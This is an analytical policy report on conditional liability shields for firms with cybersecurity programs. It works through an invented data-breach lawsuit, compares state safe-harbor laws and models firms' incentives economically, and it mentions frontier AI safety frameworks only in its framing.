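# Liability safe harbors for firms that adopt safety frameworks: what the evidence shows, and whether they would improve frontier AI safety

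## How a conditional liability shield works in a lawsuit

A liability safe harbor is a rule that reduces or removes a firm's legal liability for a harm if the firm met stated conditions before the harm occurred. Firms often qualify by organizing their work according to a published framework. Ohio adopted a widely copied law of this kind for data breaches in 2018, and legislators have since enacted or proposed similar protection for companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), including frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Supporters hope this protection will encourage firms to adopt safer practices. Whether it does depends on how much the protection helps a firm that is sued, which varies a good deal with its legal form.

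"Conditional shield" is a more exact name than "safe harbor", which has other uses in technology policy. "Safe harbor" can mean a promise by a company or legislature that outside researchers who probe a system for flaws in good faith will not be sued or lose their accounts. A conditional shield instead protects the firm whose product or system was involved in the harm. Safe Harbor was also the name of a scheme that, from 2000, let American companies receive personal data from the European Union if they certified that they followed a set of privacy principles. The EU's Court of Justice struck it down in 2015.

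A security framework is a published set of practices for protecting data and systems, written by outsiders and used by many firms. Examples include the Cybersecurity Framework from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the international standard ISO 27001. A safety framework, by contrast, is an AI developer's own written plan for finding, measuring and limiting severe risks from its models, such as the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. A court can compare a hospital's practices with a security framework that the hospital did not write, but a law that rewarded a developer for following its own safety framework would let the developer choose the standard it is judged by, unless the law also specified what the framework must contain.

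### Negligence and the trouble with "reasonable"

People who sue over a data breach usually accuse the firm of negligence, among other things. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, divides negligence into four elements:

- **Duty.** The defendant owed the plaintiff some level of care.
- **Breach.** The defendant fell short of that level. (This is a breach of duty, which is a different thing from a data breach.)
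- **Causation.** The injury would not have happened without the breach of duty, and the link between them is direct enough that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated the injury.
- **Damage.** The plaintiff suffered an injury that the law recognizes. Courts have been less willing to accept purely financial loss than physical injury or damaged property.

The plaintiff must prove all four by a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning that each is more likely true than not, according to the U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases*. *Motor Vehicle Negligence* (2024), a model instruction for Massachusetts judges, puts the same burden on an injured person who sues a driver for negligence. If the evidence on any one element is evenly balanced, the defendant wins.

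For a firm planning its security budget, breach of duty is the hardest element to predict. The usual standard is reasonable care, and there is no list of what that includes. In *Standards of Care and Safe Harbors in Software Liability*, law professors Bambauer and Teplinsky (2024) compare it with the standard in medicine, where a doctor must act as a reasonably prudent colleague would but need not give the best care possible. A company can meet the standard and still lose its data to a capable attacker. But it learns whether it met the standard only after an attack, from a judge or jury who know which gap the attacker used. Bambauer and Teplinsky expect this uncertainty to lead some firms to overspend to be safe and others to gamble that they will escape liability. Their earlier article, *Shields Up For Software* (2023), points out that courts also make mistakes, clearing some careless firms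 and holding some careful ones liable.

The Conference of Western Attorneys General's *CWAG Safe Harbor Working Paper* (2021) records the discussions of a working group of officials and businesses, which found companies asking, "Am I doing enough?" A conditional shield is meant to answer them in advance by giving them a known framework in place of the open question of what counts as reasonable care.

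### An invented suit, from complaint to trial

Suppose a thief steals the records of 200,000 people from Millbrook, a pharmacy chain with customers in two states. The thief logs in with a vendor's stolen password, through a server that does not require a second proof of identity. Millbrook has a written security program, modeled on the NIST framework, that requires this second proof for all remote access. But an engineer exempted this one server during a software migration, and nobody reversed the exemption. Ruth Okafor, a customer, spends $60 on credit monitoring and sues on behalf of herself and everyone else whose records the thief took.

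At $60 each, the class claims $12 million. That is enough for federal court, which hears class actions with at least 100 members, more than $5 million at stake and a class member from a different state than the defendant. *Tucker v. Marietta Area Health Care* (2023), in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio, is a real case of about this size. It followed an attack on a health system that held the records of some 216,000 patients. Okafor's complaint, like the one in *Tucker*, alleges negligence, breach of contract and unjust enrichment, meaning that the firm kept money that customers paid partly for security and did not spend it on security.

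Millbrook can move to dismiss before it answers the complaint. At this stage the judge assumes that Okafor's factual allegations are true and asks only whether they would plausibly make Millbrook liable. The health system in *Tucker* won dismissal of both negligence counts and both contract counts this way. The court dismissed the negligence counts under the economic loss doctrine, an old rule that bars Ohio plaintiffs from recovering purely financial losses in tort. Ohio's shield does not appear in the opinion. Claims for breach of fiduciary duty, unjust enrichment and a declaration of the parties' rights went forward, and the class allegations stayed in the case.

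Other plaintiffs in Ohio have done better. Mealey's (2021) reported that a federal judge there let most of a couple's negligence and privacy claims proceed against a mortgage servicer that had shared their data. In 2025 a state appeals court revived a woman's suit over a breach of the unemployment compensation system, after the trial court had dismissed it for lack of standing. The appeals judges found that she had alleged concrete, present harms (Arnold 2025, *Appellate panel reverses lower court's decision in data breach case*). This example therefore assumes that Okafor's negligence claim survives.

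Millbrook's shield has not affected the case yet. In Ohio and the states that copied it, the shield is an affirmative defense, which the sued firm must raise and prove. If the firm succeeds, the claim fails even if everything the plaintiff alleges is true. In *Luna Vanegas v. Signet Builders, Inc*, an overtime-pay dispute, the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained that a defendant must plead an affirmative defense in its answer and that a complaint need not anticipate or refute one. A judge can dismiss early on such a defense only in the rare case where the complaint itself proves it. The employer there relied on a farm-work exemption that depended on many facts about who normally builds livestock sheds, and the court reversed the dismissal. The Sixth Circuit's *Jamie Michalak v. LVNV Funding, LLC* (2015), which binds federal courts in Ohio, likewise put the burden of pleading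 and proving a defense on the defendant. Okafor's lawyers are very unlikely to write in their complaint that Millbrook conformed to the NIST framework, so the judge has no basis for dismissing the case early under the shield.

Next comes discovery, in which the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses under oath. Okafor's lawyers find the exempted server, and their expert testifies that Millbrook did not comply with its own program. Millbrook's expert replies that the framework calls for sensible management of risk across the whole company, and that one lapse does not make the company noncompliant. KMK Law, an Ohio law firm, predicted this kind of argument in 2018. It wrote that whether a program "reasonably conforms" to a framework, as the statute requires, would generally be a question of fact on which the company carries the burden. The two sides are therefore arguing again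 about what is reasonable, which the shield was supposed to prevent. The attorneys general's group also expected that even a firm that had aligned itself with a standard in good faith would face an opponent who argued that it had not.

After discovery, Millbrook can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial. The judge may grant it only if no factual dispute requires a trial, and here the experts disagree about the central fact. Ohio's legislative analysts expected the law to discourage some suits and let courts "more promptly dispose" of others, according to their fiscal note, which is quoted in the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *New State-Level Safe Harbor Statutes Attempt to Curb Data Breach Litigation Risks* (2025). That could well happen where a firm's record is clean and documented, but it is much less likely where conformity is in dispute. A successful attack tends to give the plaintiff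 grounds to dispute it.

The parties will most likely settle. The U.S. Courts report that the overwhelming majority of civil cases end before trial, often on terms that are never made public. In a settlement, an affirmative defense mainly lowers the amount the defendant pays. If both sides think Okafor has an even chance of winning the full $12 million, her negligence claim is worth about $6 million. If they also think the shield would defeat one in three of the verdicts she would otherwise win, the claim is worth about $4 million. The shield has then saved Millbrook about $2 million without any court ruling on its security program. Millbrook has still paid for lawyers and experts, and the shield doesn't affect the contract and unjust enrichment claims because it covers only torts.

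If the case does reach a jury, the burdens of proof narrow the defense. Okafor must prove that Millbrook was careless, so if the evidence on that point is evenly balanced, Millbrook wins without needing the shield. Millbrook must prove that it conformed to the framework, so the shield fails if that evidence is evenly balanced. The defense therefore changes the verdict only if jurors believe both that Millbrook was careless and that it conformed. The main policy disagreement is whether such firms deserve protection. A supporter would say that jurors judge too harshly in hindsight, while a critic would say that the framework missed something a careful firm would have caught.

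### Five forms of protection

Legislatures have written other kinds of shield, and each would treat Okafor's suit differently.

| Form | What the law changes | Effect on Okafor's suit |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative defense | Millbrook can defeat covered claims by proving conformity | Goes through discovery; ends if the judge or jury accepts the proof |
| Rebuttable presumption | The court starts by assuming that Millbrook took reasonable care | Continues once she produces evidence of carelessness |
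| Bar on class actions | Millbrook owes nothing to a class unless its conduct was extreme | Shrinks from $12 million to her own $60 |
| Limit on damages | Millbrook pays no punitive damages | Continues, with the $12 million still at stake |
| Full immunity | Millbrook owes no damages if it met the conditions | Ends once Millbrook shows that it met them |

The default federal version of a rebuttable presumption does little in a negligence case. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, the party facing a presumption has to produce evidence against it, but the burden of persuasion does not shift. Okafor already had to prove carelessness, and the exempted server is evidence of that as well as evidence against the presumption. Different drafting can change this. The Indiana Rules of Evidence's *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally* (2014)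 add that a presumption keeps its effect even after contrary evidence comes in. For cases brought by regulators, the attorneys general's group discussed a stronger "presumption of blamelessness" that would raise the burden of proof. Under the federal SAFETY Act, which covers anti-terrorism products, the presumption follows from a government certification, so much of the argument about quality takes place before anyone is hurt.

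Tennessee and Nebraska bar class actions over cybersecurity events unless the firm's conduct amounted to gross negligence (an extreme lack of care) or worse. For Millbrook this might be the most valuable of the five protections, because few lawyers would take a $60 case. It is also the least connected to security. Crowell & Moring's *Reducing Your Exposure* (2026) compares the state laws and lists no framework among the requirements in either state, so a pharmacy with no security program would get the same protection as Millbrook unless a court found its neglect extreme.

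Connecticut's limit on damages requires a firm to have a full security program, and in return protects it only from punitive damages, which courts reserve for particularly egregious behavior. The protection lapses if the firm was grossly negligent or acted willfully, so it mainly helps firms that were merely careless, which would seldom face punitive damages anyway. Texas offers similar protection to businesses with fewer than 250 employees.

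Nevada comes closest to full immunity. A business there that meets the state's card-security or encryption rules is not liable for damages from a breach, again with an exception for gross negligence or intentional misconduct. In a 2023 article, Bambauer and Teplinsky proposed a federal version for software makers. It would grant immunity for each feature that follows a listed best practice and impose automatic liability for listed worst practices, such as a built-in administrator password that nobody can change. They considered three ways to establish compliance: review after the harm, self-certification and outside testing. They judged outside testing the most effective and probably the most expensive. How compliance is established matters at least as much as the label "immunity", because if nobody checks until after the theft, Millbrook's immunity depends on the same dispute between experts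 as its affirmative defense did. Crowell & Moring reminds its clients that no form of shield stops a suit from being filed.

### Three questions for the evidence

The attorneys general's group praised Ohio's law and said it would watch whether the law drew private investment and how courts applied it. To judge whether shields improve safety, we need evidence on three questions.

Uptake of the shield can mean that a firm adopts a framework because of the shield, or that it invokes the shield when sued. A firm can do one without the other. Millbrook, for example, might have followed the NIST framework for years because its insurer insisted, and learned of the statute only when Okafor sued.

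A firm could game the shield through paper compliance, meaning that it has the documents or certificate a rule requires without the practices they describe. Millbrook's exempted server is a mild and probably innocent case. A worse case would be a program that a consultant wrote and no engineer read.

Even when firms honestly adopt the listed practices, harm falls only if those practices prevent it. Bambauer and Teplinsky concede that good data is lacking on which behaviors improve software quality and by how much. They also warn that a shield's requirements can become a ceiling, since firms that would otherwise have done more may do only what is listed. Uptake could then be high and compliance genuine without any reduction in the number of people harmed.

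## State laws that protect firms with recognized cybersecurity programs

Based on a comparison by Crowell & Moring, nine states had some form of liability shield for data breaches by April 2026. Other counts are lower. The Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that publishes one popular framework, counted five in *Texas Becomes Fifth Safe Harbor State* (2025), which must exclude Nevada, Tennessee, Nebraska and Oklahoma. Seven of the nine states make protection depend on security measures the firm took beforehand. Tennessee and Nebraska don't, so their laws cannot reward a firm for adopting a framework. Utah, Connecticut, Iowa and Texas took much of their wording from Ohio's law.

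### Ohio's act, clause by clause

Ohio's act took effect on November 2, 2018 and is now chapter 1354 of the Ohio Revised Code, *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*. It covers businesses of any size that handle personal information, including nonprofits, banks and universities. A firm can design its program to protect only "personal information", which another Ohio statute defines, or also "restricted information", which means other unencrypted details that could identify someone and expose them to identity theft. The defense applies only to breaches of the kinds of data that the program protects.

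To qualify, a firm must "create, maintain, and comply with" a written cybersecurity program with administrative, technical and physical safeguards, such as staff training, access controls and locked server rooms. The program must be designed to keep information confidential, guard against anticipated threats and prevent intrusions likely to lead to identity theft. A program can meet this design requirement even if an attack succeeds.

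The duty to comply with the program is stricter, because the word "reasonably" does not qualify it. Millbrook, the invented pharmacy chain, had a program that required a second proof of identity for all remote access, so Okafor's lawyers could argue that the exempted server violated the program even if the NIST framework allows the exemption. If Millbrook had promised a second proof only "where practicable", it would have a better defense, even with the same server exposed. The clause therefore gives firms a reason to promise as little as their framework permits.

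The program must also reasonably conform to a recognized framework. Ohio lists six, and a firm may combine them. Three come from NIST: the Cybersecurity Framework, which is the most general of the six; SP 800-53, a long catalog of controls for federal systems; and SP 800-171, a shorter set for contractors that hold government information. The others are FedRAMP, the federal program for assessing cloud services; the Center for Internet Security's Critical Security Controls; and the international ISO 27000 family.

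Regulated firms can instead qualify by following the security rules for their industry, as long as their programs reasonably conform to all of those rules. Hospitals can use the rules under HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, and banks can use those under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. These firms have to follow the rules anyway, so any gain in security would have to come from better compliance with existing law. To qualify, a merchant that follows the payment card industry's security standard must also conform to one of the six general frameworks.

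The chapter leaves open what "reasonably conforms" means. Its section headed "Reasonable conformance" is circular, because a program reasonably conforms to a recognized framework if it reasonably conforms to one of those listed. The Conference of Western Attorneys General thought some flexibility of this kind was necessary, but conceded that the standard lacked the certainty the group had set out to find.

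The required scale and scope of a program depend on the firm's size, complexity, activities, and resources, the sensitivity of its data, and the cost and availability of security tools. A dentist's office can therefore qualify with a much smaller program than a hospital chain would need. But a firm that spent too little can cite its tight budget, and a jury would have to decide how far that excuses it.

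When a framework's publisher issues a final revision, the firm has one year from the publication date to conform. A firm that combines frameworks may get more time. If one of its frameworks changes in January and another in October, the deadline for both is October of the next year.

The defense applies to tort claims alleging that a failure to implement reasonable security controls caused a breach. It covers suits brought under Ohio law or in Ohio's courts. It has no exception for gross negligence, although a grossly negligent firm would struggle to prove that it had complied with its program.

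Ohio's law does not require certification, an outside audit or registration with the state, so nobody has to review a firm's program until the firm is sued and raises the defense. Some members of the attorneys general's working group had wanted a regulator to approve each firm's security in advance. That would have settled whether the firm conformed to a framework before any breach occurred, provided the regulator could judge this reliably. Ohio's approach is cheaper for firms and for the state, but it leaves the state without a list of the firms that adopted a framework because of the law. Firms that ignore the law lose only the defense, because the law creates no new grounds for suing them.

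### How Utah, Connecticut and Iowa changed the bargain

Utah offers firms more protection than Ohio, on easier terms. The Utah Code's *Cybersecurity Affirmative Defense Act* (2021) isn't limited to tort claims, so a firm could also use the defense against a contract claim based on poor security. The act also gives firms a defense against claims that they responded badly to a breach or failed to notify the people affected, if they had written protocols for these tasks and followed them. Millbrook could raise this defense in Utah, but not in Ohio, against a customer who claimed that its warning came too late.

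Utah's law also differs in requiring only that a firm "reasonably complies" with its program, which Quinn Emanuel thought could broaden the protection. Under that wording, a firm that overlooked one server might still be protected.

A Utah firm can qualify without an outside framework if it has its own "reasonable security program", with a coordinator, trained staff, procedures to detect, prevent and respond to breaches, regular risk assessments, and adjustments as circumstances change. The statute joins this option to framework conformity with "or", and Quinn Emanuel reads the two as alternatives, although a newsletter from the law firm Wiley Rein, *Utah Establishes a Legal Safe Harbor for Companies* (2021), describes the program as an additional requirement. The option suits firms that have sound practices but no framework, but it brings back the open question of what is reasonable. Wiley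 Rein also notes that Utah's list of frameworks omits the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, so a firm that follows it would probably have to qualify through its own program.

Unlike Ohio, Utah denies the defense to a firm that had actual notice of a threat, did not take known remedial steps within a reasonable time, and suffered a breach because of that threat. If the vendor had warned Millbrook that someone had stolen its password, and Millbrook had left the account open for a month, Millbrook would probably have lost the defense. But the statute does not count a risk assessment as notice. Counting it would give firms a reason not to look for their own weaknesses, but excluding it means that Millbrook could find the exempted server in its annual assessment, do nothing, and keep the defense unless Okafor showed that the inaction violated the program.

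Connecticut's bill began as a full affirmative defense. A House amendment limited the protection to punitive damages and excluded firms guilty of certain conduct, according to a staff analysis for the Connecticut General Assembly (2021). The enacted section, in the Connecticut General Assembly's *Miscellaneous Provisions*, is more demanding than Ohio's. The program must conform to a framework rather than "reasonably" conform, and the firm has six months to comply when the framework is revised. The section also omits the firm's resources from the factors that determine the program's scale. A Connecticut business would therefore do the same work as an Ohio business, in less time, for much less protection. The act does not affect class certification or the attorney general's powers.

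Iowa kept Ohio's defense and its six general frameworks but replaced the list of scaling factors with a spending test. Under the Iowa Code's *Tort Liability*, a program is big enough if it costs at least as much as the firm's "maximum probable loss". The firm calculates this figure by multiplying the damage from each breach that could reasonably occur by the probability of that damage, then taking the largest result.

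Suppose Millbrook had stores in Iowa and foresaw two possible breaches in the coming year. Theft of its whole customer file would do $12 million of damage and has a 5 percent chance, for an expected loss of $600,000. A leak through a vendor would do $3 million of damage and has a 30 percent chance, for an expected loss of $900,000. The maximum probable loss is therefore $900,000, even though the vendor leak would do less damage. If Millbrook's program costs $700,000 a year, it falls $200,000 short of that amount.

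Millbrook could spend the extra $200,000, or it could decide that the chance of a vendor leak is 20 percent. With that estimate, probability times damage would be $600,000 in both cases, and the existing budget would pass. The statute requires a fresh evaluation at least once a year but leaves the estimate to the firm. It does not specify the period over which to measure the probability, or whether "damage" means the firm's losses, its customers' losses or both. If Millbrook counted only its own losses, the threshold could be far lower. The test also measures spending rather than security, so buying an expensive security tool would help a firm pass even if nobody configured it.

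Quinn Emanuel expected the spending test to make Iowa's law much less useful, since a firm facing $5 million in probable losses would have to spend at least $5 million on its program. But firms may not have to meet the test. Under a later paragraph, a firm satisfies "all requirements of this section" if its program reasonably conforms to a recognized framework. Read literally, that paragraph makes conformity sufficient. However, this reading would give the spending test no effect, and courts generally try to give every provision some effect. Lawyers have not settled the question. Wilson Elser's *States Enact Safe Harbor Laws that Provide Affirmative Defenses* (2024) treats the spending as mandatory, while Crowell & Moring's summary of the requirements omits it. Both provisions remain in the 2026 edition of the Iowa Code's *Affirmative defenses* (2023).

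### Small businesses, hospitals and card payments

Texas restricted its shield against exemplary damages, its term for punitive damages, to small firms. Under the Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Cybersecurity Program* (2025), the requirements rise in three steps:

- **Fewer than 20 employees:** "simplified requirements", including password policies and staff training.
- **20 to 99 employees:** "moderate requirements", including the most basic tier of the Center for Internet Security's controls.
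- **100 to 249 employees:** conformity with a listed framework.

Texas's tiers are more concrete than Ohio's list of factors, but they may conflict with a separate clause that requires every program to conform to a recognized framework, even at a firm of 12 people. If that clause governs, the simplified tier gives small firms little relief. Texas also accepts more frameworks than Ohio, including "other similar frameworks or standards", which could let a firm argue that almost any respectable checklist qualifies.

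*Texas Provides Small Businesses with Limited Immunity for Some Data Breaches*, by the corporate defense firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, called the Texas law a worrying retreat from other states' progress and pointed out that it does not explain what makes a business "in" Texas. But Texas protects firms more than Connecticut does in one respect, because its law has no exception for gross negligence and Connecticut's does.

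The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2610*, as introduced, had no limit on company size. There is a reasonable case for omitting one. The attorneys general's working group generally agreed that size should not matter, because stolen data does the same harm whether it came from a large or small company.

Oklahoma's 2023 law covers only hospitals, which have an affirmative defense to tort claims if they reasonably conform to federal health-data security rules. A broader law took effect on January 1, 2026. Plural Policy's *SB 626* (2025) shows that it became law without the governor's signature. The law protects anyone who keeps computerized personal information if they use "reasonable safeguards" and give the breach notices that the act requires.

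A firm that meets Oklahoma's condition avoids civil penalties and has a defense in suits filed under the notification act. As Crowell & Moring describes it, the defense does not cover ordinary negligence suits like Okafor's. The notice to the attorney general must describe any reasonable safeguards the firm uses, according to Inside Privacy's *Oklahoma Substantially Amends Its Data Breach Notification Statute*. The state will therefore collect accounts of firms' security after breaches whether or not anybody sues, and researchers could find these accounts useful.

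Nevada's liability shield predates Ohio's by almost nine years, although lawyers often call Ohio's the first. The Nevada Revised Statutes' *Security and Privacy of Personal Information* requires businesses that accept payment cards to follow the card industry's security standard for those transactions. Other businesses must encrypt personal information when they send it electronically outside their own secure systems or move a storage device beyond their control. These requirements are mandatory, whereas Ohio's program is voluntary. Nevada gives near-total immunity to a business that fulfills its duty.

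Nevada's law protects firms against liability for more kinds of breach than its security requirements address. A shop has to follow the card standard only for card sales, yet on the wording of the statute it would also owe no damages if a thief took its employees' Social Security numbers. A firm that takes no cards qualifies by encrypting data that leaves its control, but this would not stop an intruder who logs in with a stolen password. Statistical evidence would be needed to tell whether the card standard or encryption reduces breaches at all.

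### Tennessee and Nebraska ask for nothing in return

The single operative sentence of the Tennessee General Assembly's *Public Chapter No. 991* (2024) bars class actions over a "cybersecurity event", except in cases of gross negligence or willful and wanton misconduct. The Nebraska Legislature's *LB241* (2025) is nearly identical. Neither law mentions a program, a framework or a safeguard. Tennessee's definition of a cybersecurity event includes the disruption of a system, so the bar covers ransomware that locks files without stealing them. Ohio's defense covers a breach only if someone acquired data.

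The law firm Quinn Emanuel considers Tennessee's law probably the most protective in the country. But the law leaves the underlying duty of reasonable care in place (Holland & Knight, 2024), and individuals can still sue for ordinary carelessness (Wilson Elser).

These laws protect a firm only if it avoids gross negligence, which may push the worst firms to do something. But that condition gives a firm with middling security no reason to improve. Troutman Pepper's *Cybersecurity Safe Harbors* (2024) found it unclear what Tennessee's courts would consider grossly negligent in cybersecurity, and advised companies to build strong programs and document them. Some may do so because the law is unclear, but that incentive should weaken as courts clarify it.

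| State and year in force | Who is covered | Condition | Protection | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada (2010) | Businesses and public bodies that handle personal information | Card-security standard if they take cards; otherwise encryption of data leaving their control | No damages for a breach | Gross negligence, intentional misconduct |
| Ohio (2018) | Businesses of any size, nonprofits, universities | Written program that reasonably conforms to a listed framework | Affirmative defense | Tort claims only |
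| Utah (2021) | Individuals and organizations | Written program based on a listed framework or on the firm's own reasonable design | Affirmative defense, including to response and notification claims | Known threat that the firm failed to fix in time |
| Connecticut (2021) | Businesses of any size, nonprofits | Written program that conforms to a listed framework | No punitive damages in tort suits | Gross negligence, willful or wanton conduct |
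| Iowa (2023) | Businesses of any size, nonprofits | As in Ohio, perhaps with spending at least equal to maximum probable loss | Affirmative defense | Tort claims only |
| Oklahoma (enacted 2023) | Hospitals | Reasonable conformity with federal health-data security rules | Affirmative defense | Tort claims only |
| Tennessee (2024) | Private entities | None | No liability in class actions | Gross negligence, willful and wanton misconduct; individual suits continue |
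| Texas (2025) | Businesses with fewer than 250 employees | Program scaled to the number of employees | No exemplary damages | Other damages remain |
| Nebraska (2025) | Private entities | None | No liability in class actions | Willful, wanton or gross negligence; individual suits continue |
| Oklahoma (2026) | Anyone who keeps computerized personal information | Reasonable safeguards and the required breach notices | No civil penalties; affirmative defense | Only suits under the notification act |

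### What legislators wanted, and what critics objected to

The states that require a program mostly present their laws as a way to improve security. Connecticut put this aim in the title of its bill, which the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Incentivizing the Adoption of Cybersecurity Standards for Businesses* (2021) summarizes. In the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), the Texas bill's sponsor described small firms as the most vulnerable targets because they lack money, staff and expertise. The sponsor predicted that the legal protection would encourage them to invest in recognized frameworks, and stressed that many cannot afford to defend a lawsuit. The law does little about the cost of a lawsuit, because a small firm protected from exemplary damages still has to pay a lawyer and still owes ordinary damages if it loses.

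The attorneys general's working group made the fullest case for a shield. It argued that a company has less reason to invest in preventing breaches if it expects to be punished for one whatever it does. It also expected protected companies to report breaches earlier, which would give customers time to change passwords or freeze their credit. Both predictions are plausible, but the group offered no data for either. Ohio's form of shield also seems too weak to encourage earlier reporting, because a company that discloses a breach can still expect to be sued and to have to prove its defense.

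The stated concern in Tennessee and Nebraska was the cost of litigation. Holland & Knight attributed Tennessee's law to the rising cost of class actions and a series of prominent cyberattacks, particularly in healthcare. The sponsor of Nebraska's bill, Senator Bob Hallstrom, told a committee that many plaintiffs had sued without having lost money, the Panhandle Post (2025) reported. Business groups and bankers supported the bill, and the state's trial attorneys opposed it, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement*.

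During floor debate in Nebraska, opponents said the bill would weaken consumer protection and give businesses special treatment they didn't need. Senator John Cavanaugh proposed an amendment to preserve people's rights under the state's data privacy act. It failed, and the bill advanced to its final round by 29 votes to 9. The sponsor's complaint about suits by people who lost no money has some merit, but his remedy fits it poorly because the law also blocks class actions by people who did lose money.

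In 2024, two governors vetoed liability shield bills that had security conditions. Florida's bill would have given companies immunity from tort claims if they complied with the state's breach-notice law and "substantially" aligned their programs with a recognized framework. It also covered local governments. Governor Ron DeSantis vetoed it on June 26, writing that it "could result in Floridians' data being less secure" because it offered broad protection for only substantial compliance, and that it might leave consumers with inadequate recourse after a breach.

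His objection applies almost as well to Ohio's "reasonably conforms". But a law that demanded full compliance would tend to withdraw protection just when a firm needs it, because a successful attack usually reveals that some control was missing or failed. Connecticut accepted that risk, though its law offers firms only a small benefit. A legislature that wants to offer full immunity might avoid both problems by requiring someone to verify compliance before a breach, which Florida's bill did not do.

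West Virginia's bill combined Ohio's affirmative defense with Iowa's maximum probable loss. As Troutman Pepper read it, a firm could meet the requirements just by reasonably conforming to a listed framework, which Iowa's wording also seems to allow. Governor Jim Justice vetoed the bill in a letter that Quinn Emanuel dates to March 27. According to Wilson Elser, he supported its intent but feared "unintended consequences" and did not want to protect international companies such as TikTok. Ohio's definition of a business is broad enough to include such a company. A size limit like the one Texas adopted a year later would exclude it, but would also exclude the firms that hold the most data.

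Crowell & Moring's list from April 2026 includes no law from Florida or West Virginia. Florida's legislators have tried again with a higher liability standard for class actions, according to Mondaq's *Florida's Renewed Push for Cyber Litigation Reform*. Oklahoma's Senate voted 45 to 1 in March 2026 for a bill to bar class-action liability for cybersecurity events, with exceptions, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 1716* (2026). LegiPlex's *Oklahoma Senate Bill SB1716* (2026) lists a referral on March 30 as the latest step. These bills and the laws in Tennessee and Nebraska suggest that some legislators now care more about limiting class actions than about rewarding security programs.

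## What economic models predict

Sponsors of the state laws expected legal protection to make firms invest in security. Since the 1970s, economists have studied such claims by comparing what it costs a firm to be careful with what it costs to be careless. In their models, legal protection can increase investment in security, change nothing, or leave customers less safe. The result depends largely on how much of the harm the firm expected to pay for before it had the protection.

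### One firm and four outcomes

A firm chooses an amount x to spend on care. Spending lowers p(x), the chance of a breach, though each extra dollar buys less safety than the one before. A breach does harm of size H. Some victims never sue and others settle cheaply, so the firm expects to pay for only a share of the harm, q. It picks the x that minimizes

x + q·p(x)·H

Society bears the whole harm, whoever ends up paying, and would want the x that minimizes

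x + p(x)·H

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, used nearly the same formula but kept the chance of a lawsuit separate from the limit a firm's assets put on what it can pay. Here, q covers both.

Suppose a firm like Millbrook can choose among four security budgets, and a breach would do $10 million of harm. In the last column, the harm is $50 million and the firm would pay for all of it. All the figures are invented.

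| Spending on care | Chance of breach | Cost to society | Firm's cost if q = 0.3 | Firm's cost if q = 0.1 | Firm's cost if H = $50 million, q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $1,000,000 | $300,000 | **$100,000** | $5,000,000 |
| $100,000 | 6% | $700,000 | **$280,000** | $160,000 | $3,100,000 |
| $200,000 | 4% | **$600,000** | $320,000 | $240,000 | $2,200,000 |
| $400,000 | 3% | $700,000 | $490,000 | $430,000 | **$1,900,000** |

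Society does best when the firm spends $200,000. If the firm expects to pay for 30 percent of the harm, it spends only $100,000 and expects to pay another $180,000 in liability. If the legislature then offers full immunity to any firm with a security program that costs $200,000, the firm saves $80,000 by accepting, and the chance of a breach falls from 6 to 4 percent. Victims lose their right to compensation, but as a group they are slightly better off because their expected uncompensated loss falls from $420,000 to $400,000.

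A consultant then offers the firm a $50,000 program that consists mostly of documents. The program leaves the chance of a breach at 9 percent but qualifies the firm for the shield. The firm would not buy the program for its security, because its total cost would be $320,000 without the shield. The shield cuts that total to $50,000, so the firm buys the program and drops its old precautions. The victims' expected uncompensated loss more than doubles, to $900,000.

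If the firm expects to pay for only 10 percent of the harm, it spends nothing on care and expects to pay $100,000 in liability. It therefore has no reason to spend $200,000 on the genuine program to avoid that liability, even though its security is the worst of all.

When a breach would cause $50 million in harm and the firm expects to pay for all of it, the firm spends $400,000 on security without a shield. A shield that requires $200,000 of security spending would save the firm $1.7 million, so it accepts the shield and cuts its spending in half. The chance of a breach rises from 3 to 4 percent, which adds $500,000 of expected harm to save $200,000 on security.

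A full shield attracts a firm if it costs less than the firm's current spending on care plus its expected liability. It improves security only if it also requires more care than the firm already takes. For the firm with q = 0.3, the shield must therefore cost between $100,000 and $280,000. With $10 million of harm, a $200,000 shield improves security only if q is between 0.2 and 0.5. Above 0.5, the firm already spends that much on care, so it gains immunity without changing anything.

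Most of the state shields are weaker than full immunity. The estimate of Millbrook's settlement assumed that its defense would defeat one in three verdicts. A shield of that strength would cut q from 0.3 to 0.2. The genuine program would then cost the firm a total of $280,000, the same as it pays now, while the paper program would cost $230,000. If courts treat the two programs alike, a partial shield can therefore give the firm a financial reason to adopt the paper program but not the genuine one.

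With full immunity at stake, the firm prefers the paper program unless it expects courts to reject it more than about 56 percent of the time. Checking only after a breach has one advantage, which Shavell set out in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (2012). Courts examine only the firms where harm occurred, so they can examine each one in more detail than a regulator who has to inspect every firm. Ohio's law has this advantage, but the firm with the paper program in the example has a 91 percent chance of getting through the year without anyone examining its program.

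### Uncertain standards can produce too much care or too little

The example treats q as fixed, but in a negligence case a careful firm is less likely to lose than a careless one. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, modeled firms that do not know where a court will draw the line. If F(x) is the chance that a court holds the firm liable after a breach, the firm minimizes

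x + F(x)·p(x)·H

Spending an extra dollar on care now makes a breach less likely, but the firm discounts that benefit because it might have escaped liability anyway, which leads it to take too little care. The extra dollar also lowers F, the chance that the firm has to pay full damages, and this can lead it to take too much care.

Suppose courts would always hold the firm liable if it spent nothing, 90 percent of the time if it spent $100,000, 70 percent at $200,000 and 20 percent at $400,000. The firm's total costs would be $1 million, $640,000, $480,000 and $460,000, respectively, so it would spend $400,000, twice the best amount for society. A liability shield for spending $200,000 would then make breaches more likely but reduce the total cost to society from $700,000 to $600,000. A fall in security spending can therefore benefit society, though this conclusion is only as reliable as the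 estimate of H.

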